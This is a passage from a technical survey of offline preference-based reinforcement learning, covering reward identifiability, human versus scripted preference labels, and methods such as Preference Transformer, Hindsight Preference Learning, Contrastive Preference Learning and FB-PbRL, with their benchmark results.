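labelled trajectories, where $C$ is a coverage ratio much like $C^*$. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model give the same dependence on $H$ and $C$, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. Doubling the horizon can therefore mean sixteen times as many labels. Compared with a log that has a reward on every step, this costs an additional factor of $H$, and Ren and Xie prove that with one numerical score per trajectory no algorithm can avoid that cost in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the functions the model can represent, and that people want the largest sum of step rewards.

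### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose a reward model gives every step 0.1 more than it should. For two segments of 100 steps, both totals rise by 10, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the predicted probability and the loss. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore can't reveal the error, no matter how many there are.

Often this doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that someone who wants an optimal policy only needs a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. For example, in a task without an end, adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every action by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

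Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the policy's actions can end the task. Suppose a hopping robot earns 0.2 per step until it falls, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Hopping forever is worth 20 and falling immediately is worth about 0. If we subtract 0.5 from every reward, hopping forever is worth −30 and falling immediately is still worth about 0, so the best policy is to fall as soon as possible. Both reward functions fit the annotators' labels equally well.

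An engineer therefore has to set the level of the reward by some other rule. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and changed their tasks so that no episode could end early. Zhang and Kashima's networks tended to produce large values, so they added a penalty that kept rewards near zero. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) allowed no negative rewards in hopping and walking tasks, because policies did much worse on some of these tasks without this rule. They suspect that negative rewards had encouraged policies to end episodes early.

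The scale of the rewards is also hard to determine. In the earlier example, doubling both totals raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, so the labels carry some information about scale, but only because annotators are inconsistent. If people choose the better segment only 69% of the time, the model learns that the difference is modest. With a scripted annotator that always chooses the higher total, once the model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always improves the fit slightly. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what a practical algorithm learns. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, gives more extreme weights to the logged actions when the rewards are larger.

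Rewards can also be random, so the same move may earn a reward one time and not the next. If annotators compare expected returns, their answers reveal only the average reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as mostly harmless, since reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average too.

Labels also don't add new actions to the data, so even a perfect reward model helps little if the task depends on an action the data doesn't contain.

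### Behaviour that the log doesn't contain

Shin and colleagues' experiments on new behaviour best demonstrate what the method can do. One of the researchers supplied the labels for the counter-clockwise orbit. The log had no complete lap, but it contained movement in the right direction along each part of the route. The reward model learned to score these stretches highly, and advantage-weighted regression trained a policy that joined them into a lap it could repeat indefinitely. In the maze with the forbidden region, 25 comparisons were enough to train a policy that avoided the region by taking a longer route to the goal.

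For these tasks, Shin and colleagues mainly show pictures of the resulting paths, but they give numerical results for CartPole, a standard problem in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to control a pole hinged to its top. They recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 random pushes each, and removed the usual rule that stops the trial when the pole falls, so that the pole could swing all the way around. From this log they trained one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise. They counted the steps on which the cart was in view and the pole was doing what the supervisor wanted.

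| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the random log | Steps out of 200 with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The balancing policy kept the pole up nearly five times as long as the random pushes did, which is impressive given that the logged pushes were not attempts to balance it. It still failed on almost half the steps. The two spinning tasks are nearly mirror images, so the gap between 128 and 190 suggests that the results depend a good deal on the labels or training run. Shin and colleagues do not report who labelled the CartPole segments.

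The tests on standard datasets used a scripted annotator that always preferred the segment with the higher true return. They focused on tasks where a constant reward led to poor policies, so that a good score would be evidence of a good reward model. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, the method scored 93.5 in a small maze and 86.4 in a larger one, with at most 15 labels in each. By comparison, the small maze's dataset contains about a million true reward values.

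Those scores came from advantage-weighted regression and are averages of only three runs. With conservative Q-learning in the second stage, the same way of choosing queries scored 54.8 in the small maze and 33.1 in the larger one. Performance depends on the offline algorithm as well as the learned reward, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the algorithm and the way of choosing queries interact in complicated ways.

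In the user study, six participants each answered 100 random queries about a goal location in the larger maze, and the researchers pooled the 600 answers. A reward model trained on 15 of these answers led to a policy that scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 44.8 for a random policy. This is about 87% of the way from the random score to the true-reward score, almost exactly what the scripted annotator achieved in this maze. When the answers came from one participant at a time, the average score was about 117. Judging by the robot's paths, all six participants also succeeded in teaching it to orbit counter-clockwise.

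The study is small, and locating a goal in a maze is easy to judge. But it shows that real people's answers can work about as well as a script's, which matters because much of the other evidence comes from scripts. Zhang and Kashima simulated all their annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses scripted labels in its main experiments, with crowdsourced labels as an additional test.

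### How people judge a segment

A scripted annotator adds up the true rewards and picks the larger total, exactly as the reward model assumes, but people may judge differently. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) object to two parts of the assumption. The first is that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. People watch the steps of a video in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones. The second is that every step counts equally. People are very sensitive to remarkable moments, so one stumble can outweigh several seconds of good running.

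In one set of human labels, for example, annotators comparing clips of a two-legged walking robot had to mark a clip down if the robot was about to fall, even if it had covered more ground. A plain sum of rewards can represent this rule only if the penalty for being about to fall outweighs the extra distance in every such clip.

*SP3O* (2026) raises a different problem. Two segments can have the same total reward but end in different places, and a viewer may prefer the one that ends in the better position. If the ball in one clip has just turned into the corridor that leads to the goal, most people would count that in the clip's favour, even though the ball hasn't reached the goal yet. The reward model then assigns reward to the steps in the clip for what the viewer expects to happen after it ends.

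Kim and colleagues labelled the same pairs themselves and with a script, and found high rates of disagreement in every task. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the person could see that the robot was heading the right way, but the script did not account for its direction. On some of the easier tasks, simpler reward models also led to better policies when trained on scripted labels than on human ones, so results from scripted labels can be too optimistic.

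Some goals can't be expressed as a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the label reveals only whether the whole trajectory succeeded. They prove that any offline method may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for a task with $H$ steps, or about a billion for 30 steps, even if coverage is good and actions have perfectly predictable effects. This is a worst case, but it means that the guarantees for learning from comparisons depend on the assumption that the goal is a sum.

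### Rewards that depend on the past

Kim and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula and replace the plain total with

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

Here $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this reduces to the standard model.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes both the rewards and the weights. Its first part processes the segment in order, so its calculation at each step can use earlier steps but not later ones. A final layer turns these calculations into rewards. It also compares all the steps with one another to produce the weights, which are positive and add up to one. The program trains the whole network on the annotators' choices with the usual cross-entropy loss, without any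 labels for which moments were important.

To relabel the log, the program gives the network the trajectory leading up to each transition and records $\hat r_t$ as the reward. It does not use the weights in this step, so they affect the policy only through the rewards the network learned alongside them.

The researchers provided the labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 for each dataset. Labelling took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. They trained the policies with implicit Q-learning and compared their model with the standard one and with a recurrent network that keeps information from earlier steps but weights them all equally. The table gives average scores. A score of 100 on the maze and locomotion tasks matches an expert policy, and the robot arm scores are success rates in per cent.

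| Tasks | True reward | Standard model | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is largest in the mazes, where the direction of travel matters and the robot can get stuck or flip over. The recurrent network did little better than the standard model there, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. In two maze segments that Kim and colleagues plotted, the predicted reward rose as the robot approached the goal, and the weights spiked when the robot made a crucial turn or flipped onto its back.

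They also used 300 comparisons to teach the hopping robot to do double backflips. The robot failed to learn this with a reward that depended only on the current state and action, presumably because its position and speed at a given moment don't show how many times it has already flipped.

However, a reward that depends on earlier steps causes a problem in the main experiments, because the policy and the value estimates still use only the current state. If the same state and action earn different rewards depending on what came before, the difference acts as noise in the value estimates, and the policy can't respond to it.

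### Rewards that depend on what follows

Gao and colleagues think that what happens later in the segment influences people's judgments more. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, a viewer will prefer that clip to one in which the person keeps their money. The standard model then gives part of the credit to buying the ticket, although tickets lose money on average.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a small test. At the start, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral one. The labelled data contain four comparisons. In two of them a lucky gamble beats the safe choice, in another a lucky gamble beats an unlucky one, and in the last the safe choice beats an unlucky gamble. Lucky gambles are therefore far more common in the labels than in reality. The researchers fitted the standard model 500 times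 from different random starting points. It predicted all four labels correctly every time, but in almost half the runs it gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one. Either ranking of the two actions fit the labels, so perfect accuracy did not show whether the reward was any good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the offline algorithm might still have found the right policy by taking the bad outcomes into account.

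Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, has three steps. First, a network called a variational autoencoder is trained on the unlabelled log. It learns to compress the steps that follow a given state and action into a short code $z$, and to estimate how likely each code is for that state and action. In most of the experiments, the code covers five steps. The second step fits a reward $\hat r(s,a,z)$ to the comparisons, again with the Bradley–Terry model, using the code for what actually happened next in each segment. The risky action can now have a high reward when followed by a win and a low one when followed by a loss.

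Finally, the program has to write a single number on each row of the log. It draws $N$ possible futures from the autoencoder, with $N = 20$, and averages the rewards:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \hat r\big(s,a,z^{(l)}\big)$$

In the gambling test, about 18 of the 20 futures would be losses, so the average for the risky action is low. The average corrects for the skewed sample in the labels because it uses the unlabelled log, which is usually much larger than the set of labels and shows how often each outcome occurs. The method gave the safe action the higher reward in all or nearly all of the 500 runs.

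For their larger tests, Gao and colleagues used human labels on simulated hopping, walking and hand-manipulation tasks, and scripted labels on robot-arm tasks. They reimplemented the competing methods, using implicit Q-learning wherever a method needed a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also trained a policy to imitate only the segments that annotators had preferred. These are their scores for the tasks with human labels, except a hammering task in which every method scored close to zero. "Mixed training data" means everything a learning program recorded until it reached medium skill.

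| Task and log | True reward | Cloning preferred segments | Standard model | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, mixed training data | 97.4 | 22.2 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| Hopping, medium and expert data | 107.4 | 5.2 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 |
| Walking, mixed training data | 82.2 | 9.0 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Walking, medium and expert data | 111.7 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 |
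| Turning a pen, human demonstrations | 78.5 | 36.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 |
| Turning a pen, half human and half cloned data | 83.4 | 31.1 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

Hindsight Preference Learning came first or close to it in every row but one, where the standard model did best. Its largest lead was on the human pen demonstrations, although the scores there varied widely between runs. It also did better than the other methods in most tests where the labelled segments came from behaviour that was either more or less skilled than the behaviour in the policy's training log. The correction for skewed samples should help in such cases.

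On the four hopping and walking datasets, Kim and colleagues reported that Preference Transformer led the standard model by an average of 21 points. The table shows a lead of only 3 points in the new implementation, mostly because the standard model did much better. On the first hopping dataset, its score rose from 11.6 to 64.3. Gao and colleagues say that choices such as how to normalise the rewards had a significant effect, and they banned negative rewards in these tasks for every reward model. So the standard model's low scores in the original study, which looked like a failure to model human judgment, may have been partly due to the arbitrary constant that comparisons can't determine. The retest did not include the mazes, where Preference Transformer had its largest lead.

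For locomotion, cloning the preferred segments failed almost completely, while the standard two-stage method worked fairly well with the same labels and the full log. This supports using a few labels to reinterpret a large amount of data. The pen results are less favourable, since cloning beat both the standard model and Preference Transformer. The first of the pen logs holds only 25 human demonstrations, and cloning works best when it copies skilled people.

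Both of the improved models still assign one number to each row. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this is itself a mistake. Annotators' choices train the model to score whole segments, but the offline algorithm then relies on its scores for individual steps, which were never checked against any label. They say this mismatch severely damages credit assignment over time. Their method updates the policy using estimates of how much better or worse a whole segment was than expected, and it consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

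## The case for training a policy on comparisons without a reward model

In the two-stage method, a reward model turns judgments of whole segments into a reward for every step. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four neural networks in such a system: the reward model, one or two networks that estimate value, and the policy. An error in the reward model carries over into the value estimates and then into the policy, and it can grow along the way. Several groups have concluded that a separate reward model is a needless source of error.

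In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) plotted a reward model's predictions for the hopping robot against the true rewards, and the two matched poorly. They argue that it is easier to predict which of two segments a person will prefer than to predict rewards. The labels show directly whether a predicted preference is right, but no label gives the correct reward for a single step. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) add that a single number per step may hold too little information to describe a complex task, and that a policy can exploit loopholes in a badly calibrated reward.

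A reward model also adds settings to choose, such as its size, its learning rate and when to stop training. Hejna and Sadigh found that training the reward model for too little or too long led to worse policies. Finding the right stopping point usually means holding back some labels to check against, and labels are expensive to collect.

### Working backwards from a value function

Q-learning computes values from rewards. Inverse Preference Learning does the calculation in reverse. Once the estimates have settled for a given policy, $Q(s,a)$ equals the reward for the step plus the discounted value $V(s')$ of the next state, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward:

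$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

If a push has a $Q$ of 10 and leads to a state worth 9.5, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the implied reward is $10 - 0.99 \times 9.5$, or about 0.6. For a fixed policy, each $Q$ function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so Hejna and Sadigh see no reason to learn both. IQ-Learn uses the same subtraction to infer a demonstrator's reward.

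To train on a labelled pair, the program adds up $r_Q$ over each segment, puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts $Q$ to make the annotator's choice more likely. Between these updates, it revises $V$ on the whole log using the rule from an ordinary offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning in most of the experiments. It then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ is high for their state.

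Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the rewards undetermined, which is a problem here too. The labels don't prevent the implied rewards from rising together, so $Q$ can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of $r_Q$. Without it, the score on one hopping dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

Inverse Preference Learning tested its method on eight sets of human labels from the Preference Transformer study, covering hopping, walking and robot-arm tasks. It compared the method with its own version of the standard two-stage approach, which used a carefully tuned reward model and the same data augmentation. The two-stage version averaged 83.7 over the eight tasks, against 79.2 for Inverse Preference Learning, and scored higher on six of them. Most of the gaps were small, but on one hopping dataset the two-stage version scored 103.0 against 74.5. Without a reward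 model, results varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 instead of 8.2, and the system had 20% fewer parameters, but the experiment doesn't show that removing the reward model leads to better policies.

Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the method can be unstable, and its scores often peaked before the end of training. The implied reward shifts with every change to $Q$, whereas a finished reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

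### Judging by regret

Another line of work starts from how people choose between clips. People often prefer a clip in which the ball is heading for the goal, even if it hasn't arrived. The standard model doesn't account for this preference if the only reward is 1 point for arriving, because every clip that ends short of the goal has a total reward of zero.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The regret of an action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the return from acting as well as possible from state $s$ and $Q^*$ is the quantity that Q-learning estimates. If the ball is 10 steps from the goal, its state is worth about $0.99^{10}$, or 0.904. A push in the wrong direction uses one step and leaves 11 more, so it is worth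 $0.99^{12}$, or 0.886. Its regret is 0.018, while a push in the right direction has zero regret. In human preferences that Knox and colleagues collected, regret described people's choices better than total reward did and led to policies that better matched what people wanted.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, showed that this assumption lets a program train a policy directly. Their derivation begins with the advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is regret with the sign reversed. Putting advantages where the Bradley–Terry model has rewards gives the probability that an annotator prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$:

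$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t^-,a_t^-)\right]\right)}$$

A program could fit a network to $A^*$ and derive a policy from it, but not every function is a valid advantage, and enforcing the necessary constraint on a large network is impractical. Hejna and colleagues avoid the problem by switching to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The policy maximises

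$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is then random, and it takes better actions more often in a precise way: $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and the best policy pushes left 80% of the time and right 20%, the two advantages are $-0.22$ and $-1.61$. Anyone who knows the policy's probabilities therefore knows the advantages. The last step is to substitute this expression into the preference formula, put a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and minimise the usual loss:

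$$L(\pi) = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right]\right)}$$

The outer sum runs over all labelled pairs. The formula no longer contains the reward or the value function, so this is an ordinary supervised problem.

Suppose two segments have two steps each, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting. The policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2, and the rejected segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, whose product is 0.05. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is then $0.2/(0.2+0.05)$, or 80%, and the loss is 0.22.

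Apart from the discount, the first sum inside the brackets is the log-probability of the actions in the preferred segment, which behavioural cloning maximises. The second sum is the same quantity for the rejected segment, with a minus sign. Training therefore moves the policy towards the actions in the preferred segment and away from those in the rejected one. As in fitting a reward model, the updates shrink as the predicted preferences become more accurate, whereas cloning would go on fitting the preferred segment even then.

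Because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, a program can't raise every advantage by the same constant. Hejna and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the optimal policy when there are unlimited labels that follow the regret model. With limited labels, the loss doesn't evaluate actions outside the labelled segments, so many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody took. The remedy is a form of pessimism, adapted from An and colleagues, that multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Making both segments' actions more likely by the same amount then lowers the loss slightly, which draws the policy towards the data.

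This loss has no step that passes value back from later states to earlier ones. The annotator has to supply that information by judging regret, which already takes into account where each action leads. In the main experiments, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, the labels came from a program that had learned to succeed every time. Its value estimates were used to calculate the regret of each segment. The two-stage baseline received the same labels, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it tested the method where its central assumption held.

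Policies that succeeded about half the time produced the logs. With 10,000 comparisons, Contrastive Preference Learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions. When the policy received camera images, Contrastive Preference Learning roughly tied with the two-stage baseline. It did better when the script compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, but that is over three million comparisons, far more than people could label one pair at a time. Training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the two-stage baseline.

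Hejna and colleagues also used sets of 100 or 500 human labels from the Preference Transformer study. To learn from so few, they trained a separate network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs from the log. Their method averaged 84.8 on four hopping and walking datasets, compared with 80.1 for the standard two-stage method and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. It clearly outscored the others on one hopping dataset but scored only 48.3 on a walking dataset where they scored above 70. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single annotator for that dataset followed fixed rules that don't match the regret model.

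*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method, partly because reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult.

### Staying close to preferred behaviour

An and colleagues need no theory of regret. They assume that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one, and they measure the likeness directly. For a segment $\sigma$ of $T$ steps, the distance is

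$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\,\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert\,\big]$$

which is the average gap between the action the policy would take and the one in the log. A logistic loss then rewards the policy for being closer to $\sigma^+$ than to $\sigma^-$.

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) also trains a network on the human labels to predict preferences between whole segments, then uses its predictions to train the policy on pairs from the rest of the log. An and colleagues noticed that these predictions could change sharply between two almost identical segments, so they added a penalty that keeps the predicted preference near 50% when segments overlap heavily.

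With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets, against 67.8 for Preference Transformer combined with implicit Q-learning. On two datasets in which a robot hand with 24 controls turns a pen, it averaged 75.7 against 48.0. Implicit Q-learning averaged only 52.6 on the pen datasets even with the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that value estimates become unreliable when an action has so many dimensions. DPPO probably also did well because it resembles cloning, which also beat Preference Transformer on the pen tasks in Gao and colleagues' tests.

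Kang and colleagues' method, called OPPO, learns to reproduce every kind of behaviour in the log and then looks for the best kind. An encoder compresses each trajectory into a vector $z$, and a policy that receives $z$ as an extra input learns to recreate the trajectory. The program also searches for a vector $z^*$ that lies close to the vectors of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones, by reducing

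$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. The comparisons also adjust the encoder, so that differences people care about show up in the vectors. In use, the policy receives $z^*$.

Over nine locomotion datasets with scripted labels, the policy scored a total of 717.7 when given $z^*$. It scored 581.9 when given the vector of the best trajectory in each log, so the search found a better vector than that of the best recorded example. A similar policy, trained on a learned reward and given a target return instead of $z$, came closer at 683.0. With human labels on four of these datasets, OPPO totalled 382.2, compared with 334.9 for Preference Transformer.

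### Learning where actions lead before collecting labels

These methods do most of their learning after they receive preference labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents FB-PbRL, which instead trains first on the unlabelled log to learn which states each action tends to lead to. It then needs the comparisons mainly to identify the task.

The underlying quantity is the successor measure, $M^\pi(s,a,X)$. It is the expected number of future visits to a set of state-action pairs $X$, with later visits discounted, when a program takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If a program knows these numbers, it can work out the value of an action for any reward by multiplying and adding:

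$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,\{(s',a')\})\; r(s',a')$$

Suppose a push leads to three discounted visits to a square worth 1 point and two to a square worth $-1$, so its value is $3 - 2 = 1$. Swapping the two rewards changes the push's value to $-1$ without requiring anything about the maze to be relearned.

A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large. The forward–backward method, which gives FB-PbRL its first two letters, uses two networks that each output a vector of a few hundred numbers or fewer. The forward vector $F(s,a,z)$ describes where an action leads, and the backward vector $B(s',a')$ describes a destination. Their inner product estimates the visits to that destination, relative to how common it is in the log. The task vector $z$ specifies which policy the program follows afterwards. For a known reward, the right vector is an average over the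 log,

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big]$$

and the value of an action is then $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy picks the action with the highest value. The program learns the two networks with an update much like that of Q-learning, in which visits from one state build on visits from the next, so it can still join pieces of different trajectories. During this pre-training it practises with many task vectors, some random and some taken from states in the log.

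With comparisons there is no $r$ to average. Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the backward vector, $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$. Substituting this into the formula for $z_r$ gives

$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s,a)\,B(s,a)^\top\big]\,\psi$$

Pre-training pushes the matrix in this equation towards the identity, so $z$ is approximately $\psi$. Let $z_\sigma$ be the average backward vector over a segment. The segment's average reward is then about $z^\top z_\sigma$, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

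$$L(z) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^+}}}{e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^+}} + e^{z^\top z_{\sigma^-}}}\right]$$

This is logistic regression. With the networks fixed, the only unknowns are the entries of $z$, and the loss is convex in them, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

A vector found this way can still lie far from the vectors of the labelled segments, because pre-training did not target a particular task. The full method therefore fine-tunes everything together, alternating among updating the visit estimates for the current $z$, adjusting $z$ and the backward network to fit the comparisons, and improving the policy.

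Yang and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated control tasks in four domains: a two-legged cheetah, a walking robot, a four-legged robot and a ball in a four-room maze (PointMass). Each domain's log held five million transitions from a program that explored for novelty without attempting any of the tasks. A script labelled 2,000 pairs per task.

Two of the five competing methods are DPPO and OPPO. The other three learn an explicit reward and train with implicit Q-learning: OPRL, from Shin and colleagues; CLARIFY, which tries to choose more informative queries; and LiRE, which builds ranked lists of segments. The table shows average returns by domain, out of a maximum of 1,000 per task.

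| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202.3 | 250.7 | 276.4 | 271.5 | 313.4 | 423.7 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 242.3 | 247.5 | 253.8 | 248.9 | 232.5 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Four-legged robot | 309.1 | 569.3 | 631.1 | 602.9 | 378.7 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 16.3 | 24.1 | 337.5 | 317.8 | 102.3 | 69.1 | 570.8 |

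(The paper prints Cheetah averages of 200.9 for OPPO and 344.7 for the search alone, but its own task scores average 250.7 and 423.7.)

The full method performed best in every domain by a wide margin. DPPO and OPPO, which also avoid a reward model, trailed OPRL in all four domains. Both depend on imitating logged behaviour, and these logs contain little worth imitating. The full method's lead is therefore stronger evidence for pre-training on the log than for dropping the reward model.

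A further experiment helps separate the effect of pre-training from that of learning the task vector directly. Yang and colleagues kept the pre-trained networks but fine-tuned them with an explicit Bradley–Terry reward model. This version averaged 536.6 on Cheetah, 600.6 on Walker and 714.1 on the four-legged robot, worse than the full method in each domain but better than all five competitors. On Cheetah and Walker, it kept about 70% of the full method's lead over the best competitor. Learning the task vector directly helped, but most of the gain in those two domains came with the pre-training.

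On PointMass, the full method did poorly when the goal was in the bottom-right room, averaging 6.2 compared with 78.2 for CLARIFY and 53.2 for OPRL. The exploring program had started in the top-left room and seldom reached the opposite corner, so there was little data on how to get there. Poor coverage may not fully explain this result. In a separate test that allowed each method 10,000 transitions to identify the task, the forward–backward method with true rewards averaged 236.1 for this goal, though its results varied greatly, while FB-PbRL with comparisons averaged 51.4. Yang and colleagues also blame the short segments in that test, which often gave no clear sense of direction.

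Scores on tasks with human labels were more mixed.

| Task | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, human demonstrations | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Turning a pen, half human and half cloned data | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Pressing a button from above | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

DPPO came first on the human pen demonstrations, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data for pre-training. The lead over LiRE in the button task is well within the variation between runs. The pen scores are also hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels for the first log, and 55% for the second, contradict the true reward, so random answers would agree with it more often. The annotators may have looked for something that the official reward doesn't measure, or the policies may have scored well mainly by staying near skilled behaviour. The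 second explanation is plausible because FB-PbRL performed poorly on these tasks until Yang and colleagues added a component that clones the logged actions.

### Where the reward went

Several of these methods still contain a reward in another form. Inverse Preference Learning defines the reward as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state, which Hejna and Sadigh call an implicit reward. In FB-PbRL, the task vector $z$ contains the weights of a linear reward, so anyone with the backward network can compute the missing reward for each row of the log as $B(s,a)^\top z$.

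The policy that Contrastive Preference Learning produces also defines a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that $\pi$ is the optimal maximum-entropy policy for the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. They present this as an advantage because the policy is optimal for some reward however few labels there are, but that reward may differ from the one the annotators had in mind.

The same is true of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models on comparisons. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method in which segments are one step long and start from the same state. *PILAF* (2025) describes DPO's reward as learned implicitly through the policy, and equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under a reference model.

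DPPO and OPPO can more fairly be said to remove the reward, since neither fits a score for each step that an offline algorithm could maximise. However, DPPO relies on a separate network to predict preferences, as did Contrastive Preference Learning when human labels were scarce. If that network misjudges a pair, the policy trains on a wrong label. Yang and colleagues say that preference predictors trained on few labels often underfit and predict poorly, so replacing the reward model with a preference predictor may only move the error from one network to the other.

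Defenders of the two-stage method can also argue that an explicit reward can be inspected and corrected. An engineer can plot it along a trajectory before training any policy, and may notice that it gives high values to resting in a corner. The method's critics, including An and colleagues and later Yang and colleagues, used such plots to show how poorly learned rewards matched the true ones. Engineers can also correct a reward, for example by removing negative values in tasks where falling ends the episode.

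An explicit reward is also reusable, since any offline algorithm can train on the same relabelled log. Inverse Preference Learning works with several algorithms too, but it has to fit the labels again each time. Contrastive Preference Learning fits the policy directly. FB-PbRL is reusable in a different way, because one round of pre-training, which took about 20 hours, serves every later task in the same domain.

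## The case that the reward often matters little

On many standard datasets, offline algorithms do about as well without the reward information that the methods described so far try to recover. Shin and colleagues first reported this in 2021, and their fuller 2023 paper gives the numbers.

They replaced every reward in logs from D4RL with either zero or that log's average reward. They trained policies on the altered logs and measured each policy's return under the true reward. The table gives results for advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three runs. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward.

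| Log | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
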